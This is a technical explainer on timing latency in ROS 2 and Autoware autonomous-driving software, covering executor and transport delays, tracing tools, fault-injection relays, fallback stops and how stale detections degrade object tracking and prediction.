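Suppose perception, planning and control have periods of 100, 100 and 30 ms and task response times of 100, 50 and 10 ms. The table traces an event that occurs just after perception has read its input.

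| Task | Wait for the timer (ms) | Task response time (ms) | Time when the task finishes (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Planning | 100 | 50 | 350 |
| Control | 30 | 10 | 390 |

Computation takes 160 ms and waiting adds 230 ms, for a total of 390 ms. At 25 m/s, the ego vehicle travels 9.75 m in that time, compared with 4 m during computation alone.

Most reaction times are shorter than this worst case. If each wait averages half a period, the average reaction time is 160 + 115 = 275 ms. However, the waits may not average out during a drive. Perception and planning have the same period here, so if their timers use the same clock and perception always takes 100 ms, the wait between them stays the same. It could be 5 ms after one start-up and 95 ms after the next.

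If each task instead starts as soon as the previous one finishes, only the wait for the sensor remains. With a sensor that delivers 10 readings a second, the bound is 100 + 160 = 260 ms. That is 130 ms less than with timers, and a vehicle moving at 25 m/s travels 3.25 m in that time.

This assumes that task response times stay the same, but switching from timers to events can change them. Zheng and colleagues calculated worst cases for three chains on a small car network with three control units. With timers throughout, the worst cases were 96, 130 and 245 ms, excluding the wait for the first reading. With events throughout, they were 36, 78 and 275 ms. The lowest-priority chain became slower because higher-priority tasks and messages could arrive in bursts and delay it. With three of the five messages back on timers, the worst cases were 66, 98 and 173 ms. Of the three designs, only this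 one met the deadlines for all three chains.

### Why the bounds fit real driving software badly

Autoware is a branching network with loops, so engineers can't calculate its delay simply by adding up periods and response times along one path. According to Yano and Azumi's 2025 paper, even the most advanced chain analyses for ROS 2 allow only one publisher for each subscription, whereas many Autoware callbacks need matching data from several. Sobhani and Kim say that earlier models each cover only one way of triggering a program that combines inputs. The trigger affects computing load as well as waiting time. With a 10 Hz LiDAR and a 30 Hz camera, such a program runs 10 times a second if it waits for both and about 40 times if it runs on every message.

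Some Autoware callbacks take every message in the queue, and others choose one by its timestamp, so the age of the data depends on which messages are waiting. To keep the calculation simple, timing analyses often assume instead that a callback takes the oldest message and uses it exactly once. The program that matches LiDAR scans to the map also creates a feedback loop, because it starts from the localization module's previous estimate, which came from earlier scan matches. It isn't obvious how to include this loop in an analysis that models the system as a chain with a beginning and an end.

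Most models also cover only CPU work, although perception runs largely on the GPU. Yano and Azumi's 2026 survey lists GPU work, memory traffic and communication among what current models omit or greatly simplify. DDS threads, for instance, compete with callbacks for the same processor cores but don't appear in the scheduling model.

Even for a simple chain, engineers need a worst-case response time for each task, which is hard to find for a neural network. If perception in the example took as long as the slowest LaneNet frame that Liu and colleagues measured, about 340 ms instead of 100 ms, the timer-driven bound would rise from 390 ms to at least 630 ms, a delay that the vehicle would almost never experience. Even that bound would not be guaranteed, because 340 ms is only the slowest time measured in one set of tests, and further tests might produce a slower frame.

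Yano and Azumi suggest calculating the part of the execution time that depends on features of the scene, such as the number of objects, and using probabilities only for the remaining variation, but they regard the problem as open.

Their 2025 paper offers a simpler interim way to schedule Autoware. The method splits the network at problematic links, such as queues and feedback, and gives each piece its own deadlines. In simulations with seven processor cores and measured Autoware execution times, a scheduler that always ran the callback due first missed fewer deadlines than two alternatives. The method assumes, based on practical experience, that the vehicle operates safely if every piece meets its deadlines. Yano and Azumi had not yet tested how the separate deadlines affect reaction time from sensor to command.

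### What better executors gain

In 2023, ROS 2 gained a second kind of executor, the events executor. It keeps a queue with an entry for every message and timer event, and checks for new work after each callback rather than after each round. By default it runs callbacks in order of arrival, so an urgent one can still wait behind several others. Teper and colleagues showed that small changes let it run callbacks by priority instead. Under certain conditions, an urgent timer callback then waits for at most one lower-priority callback, the one already running.

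In *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS 2 Graphs on Uniprocessor*, Bell, Teper and colleagues (2025) extended this method to branching networks and tested it on the Autoware reference benchmark, a simulated version of Autoware for comparing executors. They measured the time from the front and rear LiDAR sensors to the program that estimates collisions. With their scheduler, the worst-case time was under 25 ms, 63% lower than with the default executor and 61% lower than with the standard events executor.

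The test ran on one core of a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, in ten-minute runs with LiDAR data at 10 Hz. The "worst case" is the 99.7th percentile, which excludes outliers that may come from the operating system. About 18 of the 6,000 scans in each run were slower than that. The percentages imply worst cases below 70 ms for the two standard executors, so both already met the 100 ms deadline. A car at 25 m/s travels about 1 m in the roughly 40 ms saved. The saving might be larger or smaller on a full driving computer with several cores and a busy GPU.

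The general method also needs queues that deliver the newest message first, and Bell and colleagues knew of no ROS 2 transport that offers them. The benchmark works without them because no callback ever has more than one message waiting.

ROS 2 has a multi-threaded executor, but adding threads doesn't automatically solve the problem, because by default the executor runs only one callback from each node at a time. Developers have to mark which callbacks can safely run together. Casini and colleagues also report a flaw that lets high-priority callbacks keep a low-priority one from ever running.

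Changing the configuration can reduce delay without a new scheduler. In one study that Casini and colleagues describe, researchers optimized an autonomous racing car's software by choosing which nodes shared an executor, how messages were sent, and which priorities and timer periods to use. The calculated upper bound on delay fell by up to 50.2%, but the longest measured delay fell by 19.8%, because much of the improvement was in a worst case that the tests never reached.

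Other methods aim for a steady delay rather than a short one. In a technique called latency shaping, a chain computes its result as early as possible but holds it until a fixed time. This removes almost all jitter from the output but increases the average delay.

### What faster transports gain

*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) identifies message transport as the main problem. He and Shi timed Autoware on a full-size autonomous vehicle with a 64-channel LiDAR, seven cameras and a 32-core Xeon computer. Autoware took an average of 522 ms to turn sensor data into a driving decision, excluding sensor capture and actuation. Of that time, 369 ms passed between when messages were published and when they were delivered.

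| Stage | Average time (ms) | Part spent on communication (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 91 | 76 |
| Localization | 31 | 12 |
| Perception | 281 | 169 |
| Planning | 119 | 112 |
| Total | 522 | 369 |

The total adds localization time to perception time, although Autoware runs them in parallel, so it may be up to 31 ms too high. The 112 ms for planning is unlikely to be all copying time, because trajectories and lists of objects are much smaller than images and point clouds. Part of it is probably spent waiting in a queue or for a busy executor, and a faster transport may not shorten that wait.

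He and Shi's replacement, Sensor-in-Memory (SIM), avoids serialization by keeping sensor data in shared memory, in the format the programs' algorithms already use. Each sensor has two buffers. The sensor's program fills one buffer while other programs read the latest complete frame from the second. A program that reads slowly misses some frames but always gets the newest complete one.

On the vehicle, He and Shi switched only localization to SIM. Preprocessing and localization together had averaged 122 ms, too slow for a LiDAR that delivers a scan about every 100 ms. With SIM, the two stages together took less than 100 ms, and scan matching produced 9.5 results a second instead of 7.5. From the communication delay of each link, He and Shi also projected that using SIM at every stage would reduce the total delay from 522 to 290 ms, but they did not drive the vehicle in that configuration.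 At 25 m/s, a vehicle travels 5.8 m in the 232 ms that this would save.

He and Shi also measured transport alone on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer. Delivering a 640 × 480 camera image to one program took an average of 0.25 ms with SIM, 3.4 ms with Fast DDS and 4.0 ms with Zenoh, a newer alternative to DDS. Fast DDS and Zenoh both ran in modes meant to avoid copying. For a small LiDAR scan of 2,160 points, the times were 0.23, 0.69 and 0.84 ms. SIM was several times faster but saved less than 4 ms per message. It could save more time on the vehicle, whose images had 7.5 times as many pixels and whose scans had 53 times as many points.

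SIM's programs have to keep checking the memory for new frames, which takes processor time. With ten programs reading the camera images, the load from scheduling was 190% on the Jetson, compared with 111% for Fast DDS. SIM also works only within one computer, so messages to a second computer still need DDS or another network link.

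## Measuring and detecting timing faults

A faster transport helps only if message passing is slowing the system down. Engineers find out by tracing, which records the exact times of many small events while the software runs. *ros2_tracing* (Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais, 2022) notes that rosbag, the standard ROS 2 tool for recording messages, captures only the data that nodes publish. A rosbag recording doesn't show when a callback started or whether it had to wait for a processor core.

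### From tracepoints to a path

A tracepoint is a short piece of code that saves the current time and a few ID numbers whenever the program reaches it. The ros2_tracing tool places tracepoints inside ROS 2's own libraries, so developers don't have to add them to their nodes. The most important ones record when a node publishes a message and when a callback starts and ends.

Suppose a detector's callback starts at 0 ms, publishes a list of objects at 60 ms and ends at 62 ms. The tracker's callback starts at 75 ms and publishes at 80 ms. Analysis software can match the detector's message to the tracker callback that received it, then divide the 80 ms into 60 ms of computing in the detector, 15 ms between publication and callback, and 5 ms of computing in the tracker. It repeats this from node to node to reconstruct the path from the sensor to the command. The software needs the publication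 times as well as the end times because, as Yano and Azumi note in their 2026 survey, a ROS 2 callback can publish at any point while it runs.

Engineers can find out why a callback started late by also tracing the Linux kernel. Bédard and colleagues did this for a simulated driving system with a timer callback that should have run every 100 ms. The longest interval between runs was 107.8 ms. The kernel trace showed that the thread had waited 9.9 ms for a processor core because other threads and programs were competing for the same cores.

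Matching input messages to output messages is harder when a node stores a message and uses it later. In Autoware's planner, for example, one callback saves the incoming data and a separate timer callback uses it. According to Casini and colleagues, an extension of ros2_tracing finds direct links automatically, but developers have to annotate complex indirect links like this one.

The traced path can also break where data leave ROS 2. *BA-TRACE* (2026) reconstructs this path for a version of Autoware split between ROS 2 and AUTOSAR Adaptive, a software platform for production cars. The two platforms use different messaging protocols, so an ordinary trace loses track of the data at the boundary. The delay at this boundary can be large. One bridge between the platforms, described by Casini and colleagues, took about 5 ms for small messages and 80 ms for 4 MB messages.

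### Four tools and their treatment of lost messages

Tracing takes processor time, so it can lengthen the delays it measures. Bédard and colleagues measured this effect by sending messages from one node to another for an hour at each of several sizes and rates, first with tracing off and then with every tracepoint on. Tracing added an average of 0.0033 ms per message, which would come to less than 0.1 ms on a path with 20 messages. The tool saves time by recording names, such as node and topic names, once at start-up and only ID numbers after that.

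| Tool | What it records | Treatment of lost messages |
|---|---|---|
| ros2_tracing | Publications, receptions, callbacks and executor states | Leaves matching to separate analysis software |
| Autoware_Perf | Computing and communication times for nodes that the user selects | Cannot follow single messages, so it estimates the total delay statistically |
| CARET | Callbacks and messages, with extra tracepoints along the message's route | Detects messages that never arrive |
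| TILDE | A small tracking message alongside each original message | Links messages while the system runs and reports missed deadlines |

Casini and colleagues give an overhead figure only for ros2_tracing. CARET uses more tracepoints and TILDE sends extra messages, so their overhead may be higher.

Autoware_Perf's estimate has a weakness. It measures how often each step takes each length of time, then combines the steps with a calculation called convolution. For two steps, the probability of a total delay t is:

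P(t) = Σ P₁(s) × P₂(t − s)

The sum covers every way of dividing t between the two steps. The formula is correct only if the steps' delays are independent. Suppose detection and tracking each have a 10% chance of taking 100 ms longer than usual. If they are independent, both are slow on 1% of frames. If crowded scenes slow both of them, both could be slow on as many as 10% of frames, and the formula would greatly underestimate how often the longest delays occur.

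### The CARET report on Autoware

*Path Analysis* is a sample CARET report from TIER IV, the company that leads Autoware's development. It covers a path of 20 nodes, from converting raw LiDAR data through detection, tracking, prediction and planning to the final check on the control command. According to Autoware's documentation, the measurements come from version 2022.12 running on recorded sensor data, so the delays exclude actuation and may differ in current versions.

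| Response time | Mean (ms) | Median (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) | 99th percentile (ms) | Maximum (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Best" | 370 | 373 | 439 | 461 | 473 |
| "Worst" | 509 | 509 | 573 | 618 | 667 |

Both rows cover all the runs, so "worst" does not mean the slowest run. The "best" response time starts when LiDAR data enter the path, so it applies to an event that the LiDAR captures immediately. The "worst" response time also includes the longest time that an event could have waited for the next data to enter, which TIER IV calls the worst external input latency. The two correspond to L and L + T in the first section, where L is the latency and T is the interval between results.

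The means differ by 139 ms. A LiDAR that delivers ten scans a second would account for only 100 ms of this if every scan reached the end of the path. The path may therefore be skipping some scans, although the report doesn't list the LiDAR's rate or the number of lost messages.

Safety calculations need to use the higher percentiles of response time because a vehicle must also be safe when it responds slowly. At 25 m/s, it travels 12.7 m in the mean "worst" response time, 15.5 m in the 99th percentile and 16.7 m in the maximum. If an engineer used the mean to set the gap to the car ahead, the allowance for response time would be too short in about half of cases.

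### Computing, communication and idle time

*A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software* (Betz, Wen and colleagues, 2024) divides Autoware's latency into three parts. Computing time is the time a node takes to turn its input into output. Communication time is the time between the publication of a message and the callback that receives it. Idle time is the time the received data then wait for a timer in the same node.

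Autoware drove a simulated car through Tokyo, with no other traffic, 100 times on each of two computers. Each drive lasted about two minutes. The measured path has 17 callbacks and runs from LiDAR filtering through localization and planning to control. It bypasses object detection, so the computing time doesn't include running a perception network.

| Computer | Computing (ms) | Communication (ms) | Idle (ms) | Total (ms) |
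|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-core AMD | 53 | 8 | 134 | 195 |
| 32-core Arm | 135 | 11 | 113 | 259 |

On the AMD computer, data spent 69% of the time waiting for timers. Doubling the speed of every calculation would save only about 26 of the 195 ms.

The path contains three timers. With periods of 20, 100 and 30 ms, as in the Autoware configurations described earlier, data would wait an average of half a period at each timer, or 75 ms in total. The longer measured waits suggest that some timers fired late or at moments that lengthened the wait. An earlier Autoware study, which Casini and colleagues summarize, found that timers ran late when processor cores each handled two threads at once or changed their clock speed. Running the timers more often reduced idle time, as long as the computer could handle the extra work.

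Betz and colleagues also ran Autoware in containers, which are isolated software environments that share one operating system. The results on the AMD computer show that a mean can be misleading.

| Setup | Mean (ms) | 99th percentile (ms) | Maximum (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No container | 195 | 516 | 1,438 |
| One container | 185 | 301 | 554 |
| Eight containers | 179 | 383 | 903 |

Eight containers gave the lowest mean latency, but one container was much better at preventing long delays. Compared with using no containers, it reduced the mean by only 5% but the 99th percentile by 42%. *End-To-End Timing Analysis and Optimization of Multi-Executor ROS 2 Systems* (Teper, Betz and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for the racing software mentioned in the previous section. Optimization reduced its mean latency by at most 7.2%, but reduced the longest measured latency by much more.

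The mean time for the whole path is the sum of the means of its parts, but percentiles don't add up this way because the parts are seldom all slow at once. On the AMD computer without containers, the 99th percentiles for computing, communication and idle time add up to 587 ms, whereas the 99th percentile of the total was 516 ms.

Communication accounted for only 4% of the total on both computers, compared with 71% in He and Shi's measurements on a real vehicle. One likely reason is that the Autoware messages Betz and colleagues observed were between 1 and 128 kB, much smaller than raw camera images. In a separate test on the AMD computer, a 128 kB message took 0.07 ms to travel to another program and back, while an 8 MB message took 5.3 ms. He and Shi may also have counted some time spent waiting for timers as communication.

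The Technical University of Munich (TUM) entered a car in the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a racing series for full-size driverless cars. Data took an average of 305 ms to get from sensor output to controller output through the LiDAR pipeline, and 178 ms through the faster radar pipeline. The actuators added about 60 ms. In the LiDAR pipeline, grouping the points into objects took 89 ms, prediction 5 ms, planning 104 ms and control 6 ms. Message passing, waits between modules and smaller steps took the remaining 100 ms or so. At 60 m/s, the car travels about 22 m during the combined LiDAR pipeline and actuator delay of 365 ms.

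In *An Analysis of Software Latency for a High-Speed Autonomous Race Car*, Betz, Karle and colleagues (2023) used tracepoints to time these four kinds of module during fast laps, obstacle avoidance and races against other cars. They found both linear and more complex relationships in the data. Timers may cause some of this complexity, because a small change in when a result arrives can shift the next step by a whole timer period.

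*Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's later software, in which the control chain has only one timer and every later node starts when a message arrives. On a real race car, the intervals between commands deviated from the target by less than 0.57 ms. This shows that the chain had very little jitter, but it doesn't show how long the chain took to produce a command.

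### Common measuring errors

Vehicles often have several computers, each with its own clock. If the receiving computer's clock is 20 ms behind the sender's, a message that takes 15 ms appears to arrive 5 ms before it was published. This negative latency is easy to recognize as an error. If the receiver's clock is 20 ms ahead, the same message appears to take 35 ms, which looks plausible. Engineers can synchronize the clocks over the network or measure round trips, which requires only one clock. But half the round-trip time equals the one-way time only if both directions are equally fast.

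Another common error is to overwrite the capture time. A node that filters or merges data creates a new message, and its code must copy the original timestamp into that message. Suppose a detector finishes processing an image 100 ms after capture and stamps the result with the current time. If the tracker receives the result 20 ms later, it calculates an age of 20 ms instead of 120 ms. At 25 m/s, its correction for the vehicle's own motion is then 2.5 m too small. The early version of Saito and colleagues' design had a similar fault.

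The measurement may also start too late. Autoware's documentation defines the start as the LiDAR's own timestamp or, if the sensor doesn't supply one, the time when Autoware receives the data. Using the time of receipt leaves out any delay in the sensor and the cable. In a handover, Autoware counts a message as consumed when the callback starts to use it. A tool that stopped measuring when the message was received would miss its time in the queue.

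Like the dropped camera frames in the first section, lost messages don't show up in average latency. If a LiDAR delivers ten scans a second and the detector drops every other one but processes each of the others in 120 ms, the average latency stays at 120 ms, although an event can take up to 320 ms to appear in the output. Autoware's guidelines therefore recommend measuring the message rate as well as the response time. Here, the rate would fall from 10 to 5 messages a second.

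Recording too much data can disturb the system. Sagmeister and colleagues warn that logging data from the whole software stack uses a lot of the computer's capacity. Detailed traces also take a long time to convert after a drive, so their team requires every node to timestamp its messages, which lets engineers look for timing problems in an ordinary rosbag recording.

### Injecting faults with a relay node

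Rare timing faults may not occur during a test drive, so engineers cause them deliberately. ROS 2 makes this fairly easy because nodes communicate through named topics. If a LiDAR driver publishes on a topic called "points", an engineer can rename its output to "points_original" and add a relay node that receives each message and republishes it on "points". The detector still reads from "points", so its code stays the same, but the relay can hold a message for 200 ms, discard it or change its contents.

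AVFI was an early tool for testing complete driving systems in this way. In *AVFI* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues connected it to a neural network that drove a car in the CARLA simulator using camera images. The tool could delay, drop or reorder data, for example by pausing the network's output for a set number of frames and then replaying or dropping it. Traffic violations per kilometre rose significantly with the delay, although the longest delay was 2 seconds, about four times the mean "worst" response in the CARET report. AVFI also measured the time between a fault and the first violation, which is the time available to detect the fault and respond.

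*Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent relay from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia's racing team, whose software uses a framework similar to ROS. A configuration file sets the delay for each topic in milliseconds or stops the topic altogether. It can also add noise to a value or repeat an old one. A test can switch faults on at a chosen point on the track, such as the start of an overtaking manoeuvre. In one such test, the car coped with a 100 ms delay in its LiDAR-based position estimate but crashed with a 500 ms delay.

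Relays can also recreate real faults. At a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2024, measurements from the team's inertial sensors, which track acceleration and rotation, stopped for 400 ms. When the LiDAR-based position estimate drifted off the track, the software detected the error and stopped the car. Lambertini and colleagues reproduced the fault in simulation but let the car continue without the LiDAR-based estimate. It stayed close to its true path for a while, until the uncertainty in its position grew large enough to trigger a stop. The team can use such tests to decide how much uncertainty to allow before the car stops.

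In *ROS Help Desk*, Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana (2025) built a relay for ROS 2 to test a debugging assistant based on a language model. On a small simulated robot, the relay corrupted, dropped or delayed camera and LiDAR messages, and a separate script shut down nodes. A monitoring node detected all seven types of fault, but the assistant diagnosed them less reliably. When the relay delayed LiDAR data, the assistant's report named the correct type of error in only two of five attempts.

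The results of a relay test depend on whether the relay keeps the original capture timestamps. If it does, the test shows how well the system compensates for a known delay. If the relay replaces them with new timestamps, the system processes the old data as if they were current. A relay on one topic also can't reproduce the effects of an overloaded computer, which slows many nodes at once.

### Detecting late data during a drive

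In ROS 2, developers can set a DDS deadline for each topic, which is the longest permitted time between two messages. If no message arrives in that time, DDS notifies the node. This catches a detector that has crashed or slowed down, but not a constant delay. If a detector publishes every 100 ms and a relay holds each message for 300 ms, the first message arrives late, but the rest still arrive every 100 ms and meet a 120 ms deadline. DDS also has a lifespan setting that discards old messages, but it measures their age from publication rather than from sensor capture.

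To detect old data in a regular stream, a node has to subtract the capture time from the current time and compare the result with a limit. This works only if every earlier node keeps the original timestamp and the clocks agree. TILDE can check the whole path because its tracking messages link each output to the inputs used to produce it. A detector node at the end calculates the total delay and reports missed deadlines.

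In the TUM racing software, every node checks its inputs for timeouts and regularly reports its status as OK, WARN, ERROR or STALE. If a node crashes and its reports stop, a separate watchdog program marks it as STALE. A node that is still running but can no longer produce useful output reports STALE itself and stops publishing. Sagmeister and colleagues found that this gives a faster response than waiting for the watchdog to detect a timeout.

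All these checks react only after a message is late. An early-warning system monitors unfinished work. Suppose a command is due 300 ms after sensor capture, and planning and control need at least 110 ms. If perception hasn't finished within 190 ms of capture, the command will be late, and the vehicle can respond 110 ms before the deadline. Yano and Azumi describe research methods, some of them probabilistic, that compare progress with intermediate limits like this one. Warnings must leave enough time for a safe response without coming so early that they cause unnecessary stops. Yano and Azumi know of no low-overhead detector for whole paths that is ready for production vehicles and connected to a fallback.

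### Changing deadlines, degraded modes and emergency stops

The right deadline depends on the traffic. A car travelling at 25 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 52 m to stop. If it detects a stationary truck 60 m ahead, it has 8 m to spare and must start braking within about 0.3 seconds. If the truck is 90 m ahead, the car has 1.5 seconds.

*D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) presents a driving system in which a central component changes the modules' deadlines as the scene changes. When time is short, a module can switch to a faster, less accurate method. If it still misses its deadline, the system treats this as an error and runs backup code, which can, for example, pass on a less refined result. In 50 km of simulated driving, the system had 68% fewer collisions than the same software run in earlier ways.

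If a fault continues, the vehicle may have to enter a degraded mode with reduced abilities, or stop. Sagmeister and colleagues describe three kinds of stop, each for a different level of failure. After a minor fault, such as losing contact with the team's base station, the car slows to a halt with all its remaining software active. If the controller stops receiving valid trajectories, it follows an emergency trajectory that the planner had already calculated along with the normal one. The car can then stop even if the planner has crashed, but it can't react to new obstacles. If the car loses its position estimate or the controller crashes, a separate program straightens the wheels and brakes hard.

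The team needed this last option during a test on Abu Dhabi's Formula 1 track, when the driver software for the satellite and inertial sensors crashed. The localization module's status changed to STALE, and the controller's status immediately did too. The program that chooses the type of stop runs every 20 ms, but because of a programming error it took two cycles to order the emergency stop. Sagmeister and colleagues estimate that without the error, the car would have applied its brakes within about 20 ms of the first failure. At 75 m/s, the speed for which the team designed its software, a car travels 1.5 m in that time.

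On public roads, the equivalent is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, a fallback action such as a controlled stop that the vehicle takes when normal driving is no longer safe enough. In the Autoware configuration that Yano and Azumi describe, the vehicle makes an emergency stop using dead reckoning, which estimates its position from its own measured motion. Backup copies of the necessary localization, planning and control software run on both the main computer and a second one.

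The backup software has to run when other parts of the system are failing, so Yano and Azumi argue that it needs guaranteed processor time ahead of everything else. The vehicle must also detect the problem, switch to the backup and complete the manoeuvre in the time available. Researchers can analyse each step separately, but they do not yet have a method that covers the whole sequence.

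## How late detections distort tracking and prediction

By default, Autoware's tracker issues a warning when the delay in its data reaches 0.5 seconds and an error at 1.0 second, according to Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker*. A vehicle can therefore keep driving on detections that are 300 ms old without triggering either. The inaccuracy of those detections depends on how the ego vehicle and the objects around it move during the delay.

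### How far off an old detection is

Suppose the ego vehicle and an oncoming car each travel at 25 m/s and the latency, L, is 0.3 seconds. The gap between them shrinks by 15 m during the delay, so an uncorrected detection places the oncoming car 15 m too far away. Correcting for the ego vehicle's own motion removes half of this. The other half is the distance the oncoming car has covered at its own speed, v:

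position error = vL = 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 m

The correction for the ego vehicle's motion has to include rotation. *Boxi*, a 2025 paper on design decisions in robotics, gives the example of a robot turning at 200 degrees a second, for which a 1 ms timing error displaces a LiDAR point 25 m away by 8.7 cm. Cars turn more slowly but have longer delays. At 20 degrees a second, an uncorrected delay of 100 ms shifts the estimated position of an object 50 m away sideways by 1.7 m, or about half a lane.

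Moving the object forward at its last measured speed leaves two errors if it starts to accelerate or brake at a constant rate, a, just after the exposure:

position error = ½aL²

speed error = aL

For the lead car in the first section, which braked at 6 m/s² with a latency of 0.3 seconds, these are 0.27 m and 1.8 m/s. The speed error matters more because the planner needs to know where the car will be several seconds from now. If the car keeps braking and the software assumes a constant speed for another h seconds, the delay adds this much to the forecast error:

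extra error = aLh + ½aL²

For a forecast two seconds ahead, the delay adds 3.6 + 0.27 ≈ 3.9 m of error. A constant-speed forecast would be 12 m off even without the delay, so the delay increases the error by about a third.

The measured speed is also slightly out of date. If a tracker calculates speed from two positions recorded T seconds apart, it gets the average speed over that time, which for a steadily braking car is the speed halfway through it. For a car that was already braking, the speed error is therefore a(L + T/2), or 2.1 m/s with frames 100 ms apart.

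Turning has a similar effect because a turning car accelerates sideways. At 8 m/s on a curve with a radius of 16 m, the sideways acceleration is 4 m/s². After half a second, a straight-line projection is off by 0.5 m in position and about 14 degrees in heading.

### Wrong timestamps and false speeds

Overwriting the capture time, an error described in the previous section, can also make a parked car seem to move. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a parked car at 25 m/s, and its detector stamps each result with the time inference finishes. Inference takes 60 ms for the first frame, 90 ms for the second and 60 ms for the third.

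| Captured (ms) | Stamped (ms) | Parked car placed too far ahead by (m) | Apparent speed of the parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1.50 | – |
| 100 | 190 | 2.25 | 5.8 m/s away from the ego vehicle |
| 200 | 260 | 1.50 | 10.7 m/s towards the ego vehicle |

If inference always took 60 ms, the parked car would appear 1.5 m out of place in every frame, but its estimated speed would correctly be zero. With jitter, the position error caused by the wrong timestamp changes between frames, so the car appears to move. A real tracker averages over more frames, so its speed estimate would vary less than this.

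Clock errors between computers have the same effect. In an example from *The Matter of Time* (2021), a vehicle calculates an object's speed from positions reported by two roadside units. Because one unit's clock is wrong, the vehicle gets 2.34 m/s instead of 6.30 m/s. The positions are about 3.2 m apart, which implies a clock error of roughly 0.85 seconds, far more than a well-maintained system should have.

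Smaller timing errors also affect tracking. *Self-Assessment and Correction of Sensor Synchronization* (2024) simulated several sensors tracking a vehicle that moved in a straight line at constant speed. The tracker used a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. Time offsets between the sensors noticeably worsened the filter's speed estimates, even though it had the right motion model and noise levels. Correcting an offset that didn't exist also made the estimates worse, so the paper suggests leaving very small apparent offsets uncorrected.

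### Late confirmation and lost tracks

By default, Autoware Foundation's *radar object tracker* requires three detections before it publishes a new object. An older version of the documentation for the main tracker, Autoware Foundation's *multi object tracker*, also sets three detections as the threshold for a confident pedestrian, bicycle or motorbike track. The current version doesn't publish tentative tracks by default.

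Dropped frames lengthen this wait. If processed frames are T apart and each takes L to process, a pedestrian who appears just after an exposure has a confirmed track after at most 3T + L. At ten frames a second with 120 ms of latency, that is 420 ms. If the detector drops every other frame, it rises to 720 ms, and a car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) covers another 4.2 m in the extra 300 ms.

A tracker has to match new detections to existing tracks. Autoware's tracker predicts where each object should be and accepts only detections within a maximum distance of that position, by default 1 to 5 m depending on the types of object. If a car starts braking at 6 m/s² just after its last detection, a constant-speed prediction is off by 0.03 m after 0.1 seconds, 0.75 m after 0.5 seconds and 3 m after 1 second. After a long gap, the next detection can fall outside the limit and start a new track for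 the same car.

Henning, Buchholz and Dietmayer (2023), in *The Impact of Frame-Dropping on Performance and Energy Consumption for Multi-Object Tracking*, measured how skipping frames affects tracking. They used LiDAR recordings from KITTI, a public driving dataset with a scan every 100 ms, and skipped detection on a fixed share of scans. In the skipped scans, the tracker predicted the positions of cars it was already tracking. The table gives scores for cars on HOTA, a scale from 0 to 100 that combines how accurately objects are detected and how consistently their identities are kept. One column uses the dataset's labels as perfect detections, and the other uses detections from PV-RCNN, the best of the four detectors tested.

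| Share of scans processed | Time between processed scans (ms) | Score with perfect detections | Score with PV-RCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 98.0 | 77.9 |
| 50% | 200 | 90.3 | 72.6 |
| 25% | 400 | 72.8 | 62.5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 56.7 | 46.1 |

Dropping every second scan lowers the score only slightly, but the score falls steeply when the share of scans processed drops from half to a quarter. Most of the loss comes from cars the tracker misses and identities it confuses. With perfect detections on a quarter of scans, a separate measure of how precisely the tracker places the cars it finds fell only from 97.2% to 91.5%. The tracker keeps known cars roughly in the right place but can't add a new car until the next processed scan. An overloaded detector would probably do worse than the table suggests, because Henning and colleagues adjusted the system's settings to suit each rate, spaced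 the drops evenly and did not penalize late results.

If no detection matches a track for long enough, the tracker deletes it. Autoware's default limit is 1.0 second. When the object reappears, the tracker gives it a new ID and has lost its speed history. *Immortal Tracker* (2021) found that ending tracks too early caused almost all such identity switches in 3D tracking, and that predicting the paths of undetected objects with a simple Kalman filter could cut them by 96%. But keeping unmatched tracks longer also increases false positives, as *Learnable Online Graph Representations for 3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2021) notes. A vehicle might then brake for a car that has already turned off the road.

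### Small prediction errors and a car that froze

Pham and colleagues, who measured the Apollo and Autoware latencies reported above, also studied how dropped LiDAR scans affect later stages. Their first experiment used Trajectron++, a network that predicts each road user's path from its recent positions. They worked out which nuScenes scans a slow detector would drop and replaced each object's position in those scans with its previous one. In the network's input, a moving car therefore stood still for a moment and then jumped forward.

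The predictions changed very little. With PointPillars as the detector, the average error along the predicted path rose by at most 0.24 m, and the error at its end by at most 0.34 m. With CenterPoint, which dropped fewer scans, these errors rose by at most 0.06 m and 0.03 m, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Pham and colleagues attribute this tolerance partly to the detector never losing more than two scans in a row. The test may also make prediction look more robust than it is. Only 18.5% of the cars in the scenes were moving, which limited the variety of the results. The experiment also replaced missing scans without delaying the others, so it left out the staleness errors derived above.

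Their second experiment, in the AWSIM simulator, ended much worse than the first. Autoware had to drive 60 m and change lanes, with eight other vehicles travelling in the same direction, and it reached its destination in 30 seconds. When Pham and colleagues added four vehicles to the adjacent lane, the share of scans that took over 100 ms to process rose from 13.8% to 23%, and the car stopped and never completed the lane change, even when it was safe.

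In one failure, some vehicles went undetected for over a second, so the tracker deleted them. When they were detected again, the tracker had no history for them, and the predictor produced poor paths. The vehicles soon deviated from those paths, which made the planner start again. Replanning takes a lot of computation, and the autonomous car froze once it was replanning constantly.

The two results are compatible because the length of a gap matters more than the share of dropped scans. Losing two scans in a row at 10 Hz leaves a 300 ms gap between detections, which a tracker with a one-second lifetime can bridge. The tracker loses an object only after about ten misses in a row. If each scan had an independent 23% chance of being slow, a run of ten slow scans would start about once in 2.4 million scans, or once in 67 hours of driving. The slow scans in the simulation must therefore have come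 in runs, or something else, such as other traffic hiding the vehicles, must also have prevented detection. Long runs of slow scans occur on real vehicles too, as in Zhao and colleagues' recordings from Pony.ai's cars.

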